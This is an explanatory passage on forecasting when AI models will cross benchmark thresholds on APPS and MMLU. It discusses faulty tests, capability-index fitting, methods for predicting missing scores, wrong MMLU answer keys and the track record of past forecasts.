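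The remedy is to add more tests. For CodeContests, their own benchmark, Li and colleagues made small changes to existing test inputs, ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input, and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed problems that still had too few tests. These steps cut the share of wrong programs among those that passed from 62% to 4%, although many slow programs still passed.

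Some APPS tests have the opposite fault and reject correct programs. Li and colleagues examined only programs that had passed, so their 60% has no bearing on how common this is. The two faults combine as follows:

measured score = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of problems the model truly solves, f is the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and w is the share of wrong programs that they accept. If w is 30% and f is zero, a model that solves 86% of the problems scores 90%, so weak tests make the threshold easier to reach. If f is 12%, even a perfect solver scores only 88%, and no model can meet the 90% condition legitimately. These values of w and f are illustrative.

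Tests that accept wrong programs distort the scores of weak models most, because those models submit more wrong programs. As models improve and submit more correct programs, tests that reject correct programs matter more. Measured scores therefore rise more slowly than true ability, and a trend fitted to them can flatten below a threshold that models have already passed. When APPS is used to judge a 2026 model, the larger concern is f, the rejection of correct programs, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

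### Settling a question without a published score

A statement by the developers is one way to resolve Metaculus's general AI question. This is quick, and it may be the only way for a model that nobody else can use. But the developers have an interest in the answer, and their reports are often hard to check. Reuel and colleagues looked at 180 cases in which a developer and an outside tester had both reported a model's results on a benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside testers supplied 16.6%. A useful statement would give at least the difficulty level, the number of attempts and the scaffold. Even then, a claim of "over 90%" could settle a threshold question but not the introductory group, which requires an exact score.

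The question also allows a three-person panel, which can weigh contest results and decide whether faulty tests have made a threshold unreachable. Without a score, though, the panel has to make a projection like any other forecaster. For o3, the estimates at an equal rate ranged from 56% to 95% depending on the anchor. Three experts could easily disagree over such evidence, and two votes would then settle the question. A panel works better when every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of the threshold.

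Paying to run APPS on the model gives the most direct answer, but the set-up can change the result a lot. The Inspect Evals collection lists three GPT-4 scores on interview-level problems: 13.75% from a research paper, 30% from the collection's own code with a simple prompt, and 54% from another research group with a more elaborate scaffold. The 30% comes from 50 randomly chosen problems and has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 43%. For a model that scores 90%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way with 50 problems and about 1 point with all 3,000.

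A full run is affordable, so it is the best way to settle the APPS questions for any model that outsiders can use. Whoever pays should fix the model, scaffold and number of attempts in advance, so that nobody can choose a set-up to get the answer they want. A panel would still be useful afterwards to inspect a sample of the failed programs and estimate how many the tests wrongly rejected.

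## Estimating missing scores from many models and benchmarks

A forecaster can improve on the one-anchor estimate for o3 even if nobody runs the test. That estimate used three scores and left the rate between the two benchmarks unknown. Developers and outside testers have published thousands of other scores, and a statistical model can place them all on one scale and use it to estimate the missing ones.

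### The logistic model

The usual version gives each model a single number for its capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds into a success rate, so the log-odds of the score are a(C − D). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and from there a small gain in capability raises the score a lot if the benchmark is steep.

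Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best-known scale of this kind. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, a 90% score on ARC-AGI corresponds to an index value of about 156, and a 90% score on WeirdML to about 173.

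The formula also shows what the unknown rate r in the o3 estimate was. A model brings the same capability to both benchmarks, so r is the ratio of their slopes:

r = slope of APPS / slope of SWE-bench Verified

Assuming an equal rate means assuming that the two benchmarks are equally steep. This would be badly wrong for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, whose steepness differs by a factor of about 2.6.

### Fitting the scale

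*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and published scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore sets one benchmark, WinoGrande, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

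An invented example with four models and three benchmarks is small enough to solve by hand:

| Model | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Q | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| R | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| S | 88% | 73% | missing |

1. Set X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Each model's capability is then its log-odds on X, which gives −1 for P, 0 for Q, 1 for R and 2 for S.
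2. On Y, the log-odds are about −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They rise by 0.5 for each unit of capability and cross zero at Q, so Y has a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.
3. On Z, the three known scores have log-odds of about −3, −1.5 and 0. The slope is therefore 1.5, and the difficulty is 1, the capability of the model that scores 50%.
4. The missing score has log-odds of 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5, which is 82%.

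A one-anchor estimate from R at an equal rate would give 73%, because it ignores Z's steeper slope.

Real scores never fit this neatly. Suppose S had scored 80% on Y instead of 73%. Its score on X would still imply a capability of 2, but its score on Y would imply about 2.8. Holding the benchmarks' values fixed, a capability of about 2.4 gives the smallest squared error, and the estimate for Z also rises by 7 points, from 82% to 89%.

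The method fails when only one model links two benchmarks. Suppose Q is the only model tested on Z that was also tested on X or Y. Q's single score on Z is not enough to determine both Z's slope and its difficulty. A slope of 0.5 with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 3 with a difficulty of 0.5 both match Q's 18%, but the first pair predicts that S would score 38% on Z and the second predicts 99%. Testing ten more models only on Z would not help, because each would add one score and one unknown capability.

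A fitting program may still produce an answer in this situation. The current version of the index is Bayesian, so it starts from assumptions about likely values and updates them with the data. It assumes that most slopes are not too far from a typical slope. At the central starting value for their spread, 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical one. If X's slope is typical, S could score anywhere from 35% to 95% on Z. In a table of filled-in scores, the middle of that range would look like an ordinary estimate, even though it mostly reflects the starting assumption.

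A second linking model determines the slope if its capability clearly differs from the first one's, and a third can show that one of the scores is wrong. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about capability.

New benchmarks have a related problem when nearly every model scores close to zero, because the data then cover only the flat bottom of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. A forecaster who relies on that fit will tend to predict scores that are too low and threshold dates that are too late.

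### o3's APPS score on the common scale

The index includes o3 and all three Claude 3 models with APPS scores, so a forecaster can use it to repeat the o3 estimate. In the data Epoch AI used in September 2026, the index values are 117.5 for Haiku, 119.8 for Sonnet, 126.5 for Opus and 147.1 for o3.

Between Haiku and Opus, the log-odds on APPS rise by 0.66 over 9 index points, a slope of about 0.074 per point. That slope predicts 59% for Sonnet, which scored 55.9%. It predicts 92% for o3, which is 20.6 index points above Opus. The earlier estimate for o3, which started from Opus and used the rate between the two coding benchmarks, was 88%.

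The 92% estimate for o3 is only just above the threshold, and it depends heavily on Haiku's index score, which has a 90% interval of 110.5 to 120.7. The estimate is 85% at the lower end of that interval and 96% at the upper end. The projection also extends above Opus by more than twice the distance between Haiku and Opus.

The index helps explain the 48-point gap between Opus and GPT-4 on APPS. It puts the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 126.0, half a point below Opus and more than 8 points above Haiku. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's best APPS score in MapCoder was 22%, while Haiku scored 54.8% in Anthropic's test. This supports the earlier conclusion that Anthropic and the MapCoder team ran very different tests. No scale can correct for that difference by itself, so the 92% estimates what o3 would score in Anthropic's set-up.

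### Errors on hidden scores

The best way to test these methods is to hide some known scores, predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. A close match to the scores used for fitting is weaker evidence, because fitting adjusts the parameters to match those scores.

Owen (2024) predicted benchmark scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, using public models from several developers. Averages over many tasks were easier to extrapolate than scores on single tasks, partly because errors on different tasks tend to cancel out. If the errors on 20 tasks were independent and about 15 points each, the error of their average would be only about 3.4 points. Real errors are partly shared, so the gain is smaller, but a projected average is still more reliable than a projected score on one task.

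Compute is an imperfect guide because some developers get more capability than others from the same amount. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with capability measured on ordinary benchmarks. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval and compressed each model's results into three numbers. They then used a logistic curve to predict performance on a harder task from a weighted sum of those numbers.

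They tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and predicting the other 30. The errors were much smaller than when predicting from compute alone. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. This second check is strong evidence because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not exist yet.

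Ruan and colleagues also used data from weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on two benchmarks of AI agents, which are models that take many steps to complete a task. The predictions were close, but the models held out for testing were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, too few to establish a typical error.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a larger dataset of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Its predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Both figures are for scores used in the fit, so they probably overstate how well the method would predict missing ones.

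Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each prediction method on older models and testing it on the hidden scores of newer ones. One method used the general factor, a single number that summarises a model's results, calculated without the benchmark being predicted. Its typical error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for ratings from Chatbot Arena (where people vote for the better of two answers), 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date. Predictions from a model's other scores therefore had about half the error of predictions from its release date.

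The largest recent test is by Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They gathered 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the grid. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds and puts each benchmark on a comparable scale. It then predicts each score from four parts:

prediction = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

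The model's offset measures how far its scores are above or below average, and the benchmark's offset measures how far scores on that benchmark are above or below average. The correction uses two numbers per model and two per benchmark to account for a model being unusually good or bad at one kind of task. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden scores.

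Predicting scores for new releases is harder and closer to what a forecaster has to do. For each of 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the method only on models released earlier, then revealed a few of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

The improvement comes partly from how errors are counted, because the median includes revealed scores as predictions with zero error. For a model with 30 published scores, revealing ten makes a third of the errors zero. The median then falls at the edge of the most accurate quarter of the real predictions, so 2.57 is much too optimistic for a score that is really missing. This barely affects the figure for one revealed score. The 4.6-point result is a safer guide because it uses only hidden scores.

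Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to predict scores without using any results. They collected 2,290 published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test, leaving out its name and all results. GPT-5 then predicted the scores from these descriptions, with an average error of 14.7 points for papers from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for papers from 2025. Always guessing the overall average would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, respectively.

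The error was similar on the 2025 papers, which came out after GPT-5's training data ended. This suggests that GPT-5 was not just reproducing published results. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students made 140 such predictions and were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. A description is useful for judging whether a new benchmark will be easy or hard, but an error of 15 points is far too large for deciding whether a model would pass 90%.

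| What the forecaster knows | Study | Error in points | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the test | Park and colleagues | 14.8 | Mean |
| Release date | Pimpale and colleagues | 14.6 | Root mean square |
| Training compute | Pimpale and colleagues | 10.2 | Root mean square |
| Chatbot Arena rating | Pimpale and colleagues | 8.0 | Root mean square |
| General factor from other benchmarks | Pimpale and colleagues | 6.8 | Root mean square |
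| One other score of a new model | Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 9.2 | Median |
| Half of the model's scores | Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 4.6 | Median |

A median error can't be compared directly with a root mean square error, because the root mean square gives large misses extra weight and the median ignores their size. If errors followed a bell curve, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's median of 4.6 points would correspond to a root mean square of 6.8, the same as Pimpale and colleagues found for the general factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report more large misses than a bell curve would have, so their root mean square error is higher than 6.8.

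The predictions have a root-mean-square error of 6.8 points, so a model predicted to score 75% has about a three-in-four chance of scoring above 70%. The order of two models is easier to predict than their exact scores. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, BenchPress ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time.

Language models can also predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it for the missing score. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points, about the same as BenchPress's, when the names were hidden. The result with hidden names is the fairer comparison, because the names may have helped GPT-5.5 recall the scores it was supposed to predict.

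*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) presents MatrixFormer, a program trained on artificial tables to fill gaps. It can complete a table of benchmark scores without further training. All these methods use overall scores and discard the results on individual questions, as *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out. Two models that score 60% on APPS may have solved quite different problems, which could matter for a threshold on interview-level problems alone.

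### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can also extend the trend on this scale and convert the result back into benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that the highest index value had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among earlier models without reasoning training, it rose by about 6 points a year.

On this trend, scores should rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML. The trend line reached 156, which corresponds to 90% on ARC-AGI, in January 2026. It would reach 173, which corresponds to 90% on WeirdML, in March 2027.

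By November 2026 the record was already 173, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, which lists the best score of any model next to Claude Opus 4.5's own. The trend line for 12 November was at 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the record was about 5 points above the line, or four months ahead of it, and near the top of the interval. If the leading model's actual score on WeirdML matches its index value, a forecast of the WeirdML threshold from the trend would have been about four months late.

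A single result near the top of a 90% interval doesn't prove that progress has sped up, since about one in twenty results should land above the interval by chance. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a forecast made in early September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. A straight-line forecast can't account for a new training method, and its prediction interval includes only the kinds of variation already in the data.

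The index values also change when Epoch AI adds new results. Claude Opus 4.5 was at 150.0 in the September data, but Epoch AI's page for the model lists 152. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. If the revision raised all recent models by that much, it would account for two-fifths of the record's lead over the old trend line. A fair comparison would first refit the line to the current values.

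### Predicting one model from smaller versions of itself

A developer has an option that outsiders lack. It can train small models by the same method as a planned large one, test them and extrapolate. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes predicting GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval in this way, from models that used far less compute. The gap was roughly a thousandfold. The curve was:

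average of −ln(pass rate) = α × compute^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. The left side is zero if every attempt succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. Suppose it falls by 40% with every tenfold increase in compute. If a small model has a value of 2.0, or a typical pass rate of about 14%, the forecast for a model with a thousand times the compute is 0.43, or a pass rate of about 65%.

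Keeping the training method fixed removes the differences between developers that cause problems for the index. The developer can also run every test in the same set-up, so changes in score come from the model. OpenAI's forecast succeeded across a much wider gap in compute than most comparisons between public models allow.

But the forecast covered only a subset of HumanEval. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined for a problem that the small models never solve. This excludes the hardest problems, which often determine whether a model reaches a threshold as high as 90%. GPT-3's MMLU scores were an extreme case of this limitation, since its smaller versions did no better than guessing. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also notes that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, which a smooth curve for the average can hide.

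Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because they have neither the small models nor the compute figure for GPT-4. Pimpale and colleagues note that the same is true of most leading models since then. Ruan and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Within families of open models, their main capability measure rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, so anyone can make similar forecasts for a family whose developer publishes its models and training figures.

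### Specialised models

The most serious objection to a single capability number is that models have different strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model can have a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

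Studies of the general factor suggest that such differences are real but secondary. Ruan and colleagues found that one factor explained nearly 80% of the variation between their 77 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), cited by Zeng and Papailiopoulos, put the figure at 85% for 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to explain 82% of the variation between 29 models on 27 tasks. In their own data, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that one factor explained 78% to 90%, depending on the benchmarks, and that two always explained more than 90%. Those last figures come from small groups of models with no missing scores, and the group with 13 benchmarks had only six models.

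A factor that explains 80% of the variance in scores can still leave large errors. Suppose the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models. The errors then have a standard deviation of about 9 points (20 × √0.2). If the factor explains 90% of the variance, this falls to about 6 points. Both figures are close to the errors in the tests with hidden scores.

The share also depends on which models are in the sample. When the sample runs from tiny models to the strongest ones, general capability varies so much that one factor easily dominates. If the sample includes only leading models, general capability might account for a standard deviation of just 5 points. With the same 9 points of specialisation, the general factor would then explain only about a quarter of the variation. A high share from a broad sample is therefore poor evidence that one number can separate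 closely matched leading models, which are the ones thresholds usually concern.

Adding a second number partly solves the problem. In the data of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the second factor has coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is near the coding end and GPT-5.4 is near the opposite end. Greg Burnham (2025) found a similar second factor in Epoch AI's data, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness" after the models that show it most. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos allowed more than two factors, the errors on hidden scores went up, probably because a grid that is three-quarters empty has too little data to estimate the extra factors.

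The choice of evidence matters more for an APPS estimate than the number of factors. APPS problems require both working code and the kind of reasoning found in mathematics contests, so if a model is strong in only one of these, the estimate could be too high or too low. A forecaster can check for this by hiding the model's known scores on similar tests, such as LiveCodeBench, which also uses contest problems, and predicting them. If the predictions are consistently too low, the APPS estimate is probably too low as well.

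## MMLU thresholds for the average and for every subject

When OpenAI published GPT-4's average MMLU score of 86.4% in March 2023, forecasters disagreed about whether the model had also scored above 80% in each of the 57 subjects. That minimum was one milestone in a bet that Barnett and Besiroglu had offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. One commenter thought GPT-4 had probably passed. Barnett was sceptical, because a model could average 86.4% and still score below 80% in a few subjects.

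### The chance of passing in every subject

Suppose each subject has 100 questions and a model has a true accuracy of 85% in all of them. True accuracy here means the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of similar questions. On any particular 100 questions its score will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The chance of getting 81 or more right in one subject is about 89%. To pass the threshold, the model has to do this 57 times:

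chance of passing in all subjects = (chance of passing in one)^57 = 0.893^57 ≈ 0.2%

On average this model fails six subjects, although its true accuracy in every subject is 5 points above the minimum. If a score of exactly 80% counts as a pass, its chance of passing every subject rises from 0.2% to 2%.

| True accuracy in every subject | Subjects failed on average | Chance of scoring above 80% in all 57 |
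|---|---|---|
| 85% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 86.4% (GPT-4's average) | 2.7 | 6% |
| 88% | 0.8 | 43% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 89% |

The calculation assumes that the model is equally good at every subject, that each subject has 100 questions, and that luck on each question is independent. Most MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions, which reduces the role of luck and would raise the chance that a model with a true accuracy of 85% in every subject meets the threshold in all of them. Luck shared across subjects, such as a prompt format that happens to suit the model, would also raise that chance.

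Unequal ability across subjects lowers the chance and usually matters more. A model with a true accuracy of 90% in 56 subjects and 75% in the last one has an average of 89.7%, almost the same as a model at 90% in all 57. Its chance of scoring above 80% in every subject is 9%, compared with 89% for the model with equal ability. For a given average, the chance is highest when ability is equal across subjects, so 6% is a generous estimate for GPT-4.

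Later results show that Barnett was right to be sceptical. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) lists subject scores from HELM, a public leaderboard that compares many models on the same tests. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 73% in professional law, 60% in virology and 55% in college chemistry. With 100 questions, luck can move a score by about 10 points either way, so the virology and chemistry scores are much too low to be explained by bad luck. But flaws in MMLU caused a good part of the shortfall in those two subjects.

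### Wrong answers in MMLU

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts re-check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 drawn at random from each subject. The experts first judged whether each question and its four options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the one marked correct in MMLU. They also traced questions to their original sources when they could.

Some of the faults are easy to see. A formal logic question lists (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as the right answer and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as a wrong one, though they mean the same thing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. In virology, many official answers are wrong even on simple questions, probably because of an error when the students copied them from a textbook's website.

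The study estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, compared with 5.9% of those in its sample. The estimate is higher because it weights each subject by its size, and professional law, by far the largest subject, has 18% faulty questions. The reviewers found no faulty questions in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, but found 57 among the 100 virology questions.

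A good solver can still get the point on some faulty questions. If the question is unclear, the solver may correctly guess what its writer meant, and if two options are right, the solver may pick the official answer. Only a wrong official answer guarantees that a solver who answers correctly loses the point. The reviewers' counts therefore give a lower and an upper limit on a perfect solver's score. The lower limit counts only sound questions, and the upper limit counts every question except those with a wrong official answer.

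| Subject | Sound questions | Wrong official answers | Other faults | Score of a perfect solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 43 | 33 | 24 | 43–67% |
| College chemistry | 75 | 21 | 4 | 75–79% |
| Logical fallacies | 74 | 3 | 23 | 74–97% |
| Professional law | 82 | 2 | 16 | 82–98% |
| Abstract algebra | 91 | 6 | 3 | 91–94% |

In practice, solvers can score much closer to the upper limit than to the lower one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% on the logical fallacies subject, even though about a quarter of its questions are faulty.

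The older wording of Metaculus' general AI question required at least 75% in every subject. A model that always answers correctly cannot reach that threshold in virology. Even if it guessed the official answer to every unclear question, it would score only 67% on the reviewed sample. The full virology test has 166 questions, so a score of 75% takes 125 points. The 33 wrong official answers in the sample leave 133 points available, so the model could reach 75% only if the 66 unreviewed questions had no more than eight wrong official answers. At the sample's rate, they would have about 22.

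The reviewers may also have made mistakes. When three of them labelled the same virology questions, their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If eight of the 33 answers they called wrong were actually right, the upper limit on the sample would rise to 75%. To pass, a model would still need to answer everything correctly and guess the intended answer to every remaining faulty question, which is unrealistic.

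College chemistry creates a similar problem for the bet's 80% minimum, because 21 of its 100 official answers are wrong and a perfect solver gets at most 79%. The review covered all 100 questions, so there is no sampling error, and the reviewers agreed with each other much more here, with a kappa of 0.92. The Metaculus minimum of 75% was attainable, but only for a model that matched the official answer on at least 75 of the other 79 questions.

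The dispute over GPT-4 was therefore about a milestone that no model could have reached through knowledge alone, though one could have reached it by memorising the official answers, including the wrong ones. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models matched the official answers at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. If the minimum in virology were 75%, a model that knew the subject would fail, while one that had memorised the official answers from contaminated training data could pass.

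Wrong official answers affect the 90% average threshold much less than the threshold for every subject. They make up only 1.42% of MMLU, so a perfect solver would average between 93.5% and 98.6%. If the true ceiling is 96%, near the middle of that range, a model has to get about 94% of the attainable points to score 90%. The threshold is therefore harder than it looks, but still attainable.

### Model rankings without the faulty questions

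The ten models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% when the faulty questions were removed. A forecaster who saw only the first set of scores would think that every leading model of 2024 was weak in virology, even though all ten scored well above 75% on the sound questions.

The study also reports large changes in rank. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, went from 16th in virology among all the models on the HELM leaderboard to a tie for first among only ten, so the two ranks are not comparable. Each of the 43 sound questions is worth 2.3 points, and only three questions separate first place from tenth, which is far too few to say which of the ten models knows the most virology.

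Removing faulty questions cannot explain another reported change, GPT-4's drop from fifth place to last in human sexuality. GPT-4 scored 91% on all the questions and 43% on the sound ones, but only 17 of the 100 reviewed questions were faulty. Even if it had matched the official answer on all 17, it would have needed at least 74 of the 83 sound questions (89%) to reach 91% overall. The two scores probably come from different runs, or from a run in which the software failed to read many of the model's answers.

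The errors change rankings, but the evidence for how much is weak. Their effect on absolute scores, which thresholds depend on, is much clearer.

Finding faulty questions automatically would help forecasters estimate the score ceiling on other tests. Claude 3 Opus, with relevant web passages added to the prompt, flagged 84% of the faulty questions, but most of its flags were false alarms. Current models are much stronger, so this result is probably a poor guide to what they could do.

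### How reporting rules move the date

Google announced Gemini Ultra, its largest new model, in December 2023. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that Ultra scored 90.04% on MMLU and calls it the first model to exceed human experts, whose accuracy the MMLU paper had estimated at 89.8%. With the standard prompt of five solved examples, Ultra scored 83.7%.

For the higher score, Ultra reasons through each question 32 separate times. If enough of the final answers agree, the software uses the most common one. Otherwise, it ignores all 32 and uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without any written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions. If that level were 60%, for example, and 24 of the 32 attempts ended in B, the answer would be B. If no option got more than 12 votes, the software would use the model's direct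 answer.

| Model | Five solved examples | 32 sampled chains of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

Ultra leads GPT-4 by 2.75 points with sampling but trails it by 2.7 points with the standard prompt, so the choice of procedure decides which model is ahead. Google ran GPT-4 through the sampling procedure in November 2023, which makes the sampling comparison fairer than one between Ultra's 90.04% and the 86.4% OpenAI published for GPT-4. But sampling raised Ultra's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by only 0.9, so a forecaster can't convert scores between the procedures by adding a fixed amount, and a conversion based on an anchor model would be badly wrong here.

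A threshold of 90% by any method was therefore reached in December 2023. It had not been reached with the five-example prompt, for which the best score in Google's comparison was still GPT-4's 86.4%. The 90.04% score exceeded the threshold by only 0.04 points, or about six questions on a test of about 14,000, while sampling error alone is about half a point either way. The lead over human experts is no more certain, because the 89.8% figure for experts is based partly on educated guesses.

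Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a group of questions about the best MMLU score at the end of June in 2023, 2024 and 2025, has a rule of this kind. A score counts if it appears in a published paper or an official company announcement, even if only its developers can use the model. The developers must not have trained the model specifically on MMLU data. The rule doesn't limit prompting or repeated sampling, so Ultra's 90.04% would count.

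The averaging method can also decide whether a model near the threshold meets it. Metaculus' general AI question requires 90% "mean accuracy across all tasks", which could mean that each subject counts equally or that each question does. Professional law has 1,534 questions, which is 11% of the questions but less than 2% of the subjects. A model that scores 75% in law and 91% in every other subject averages 90.7% by subject and 89.3% by question. GPT-4 scored 73% in law, so such a gap between law and the other subjects is realistic.

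A threshold tied to a single format can become hard to check, because developers may stop reporting scores in that format. *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance* (Lawrence, 2023) asked Metaculus forecasters about MMLU scores with a few solved examples in the prompt. Their median date was 26 May 2025. Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025, so there is no outcome to check the forecast against.

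### Forecasts of the best average

The longest series of MMLU forecasts began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of MMLU, commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, which rewarded forecasters for accurate probabilities.

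The forecasters predicted a score of 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022, but the result was 67.5%, well outside their prediction intervals. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that they underestimated progress on the mathematics benchmark MATH by even more, and on video recognition by less. They overestimated progress on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering.

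Hypermind's software may have contributed to the miss, because it limited how wide a forecast could be and forecasters could not always express as much uncertainty as they felt. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???", referring to the standard deviation, a measure of width. Lifland later commented on Steinhardt's post, giving a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the result inside the 90% interval Lifland submitted. The central forecast would still have been 10 points too low.

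In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU accuracy in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recalls objecting at the time that developers could reach about 74% just by combining the methods behind two existing models, Chinchilla and Minerva. Chinchilla's developers had shown how to balance a model's size against the amount of its training text, and Minerva had been trained on a large amount of mathematics. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, again far outside the Hypermind forecast.

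A simple trend line would have done a little better. The best score in the MMLU paper was UnifiedQA's 48.9% in 2020, and the record in June 2022 was 67.5%. Extending a line through the log-odds of these two scores by a year gives about 76%. That is still 10 points below GPT-4's score, because the record rose more than twice as fast in that year as in the previous two.

Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters both predicted the June 2023 result well. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered a forecast that gave a 34% chance of a score higher than the actual result. Metaculus' forecast from the same day was slightly more optimistic. Both came eight months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, so they were real predictions. The Metaculus median of 86.6%, only 0.2 points from the result, is less impressive because the narrow range around it suggests that it dates from after March 2023, when forecasters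 already knew GPT-4's score and only had to judge whether another model would beat it by June.

Steinhardt had expected general increases in model size to bring most of the gain, and this seems to have been right for GPT-4, which scored 86.4% without better prompting. Steinhardt notes that known prompting methods would probably have raised the score, but nobody had formally reported such a result on MMLU. As with the APPS questions, the answer to a question about the best reported score depends on which tests people run and publish.

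Three groups forecast the MMLU score for June 2024: AI experts, "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction), and Metaculus forecasters. Karger and colleagues collected the first two groups' forecasts in a 2022 tournament. By August 2023, the Metaculus median was 90.2%. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which must therefore have been about 90%, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile.

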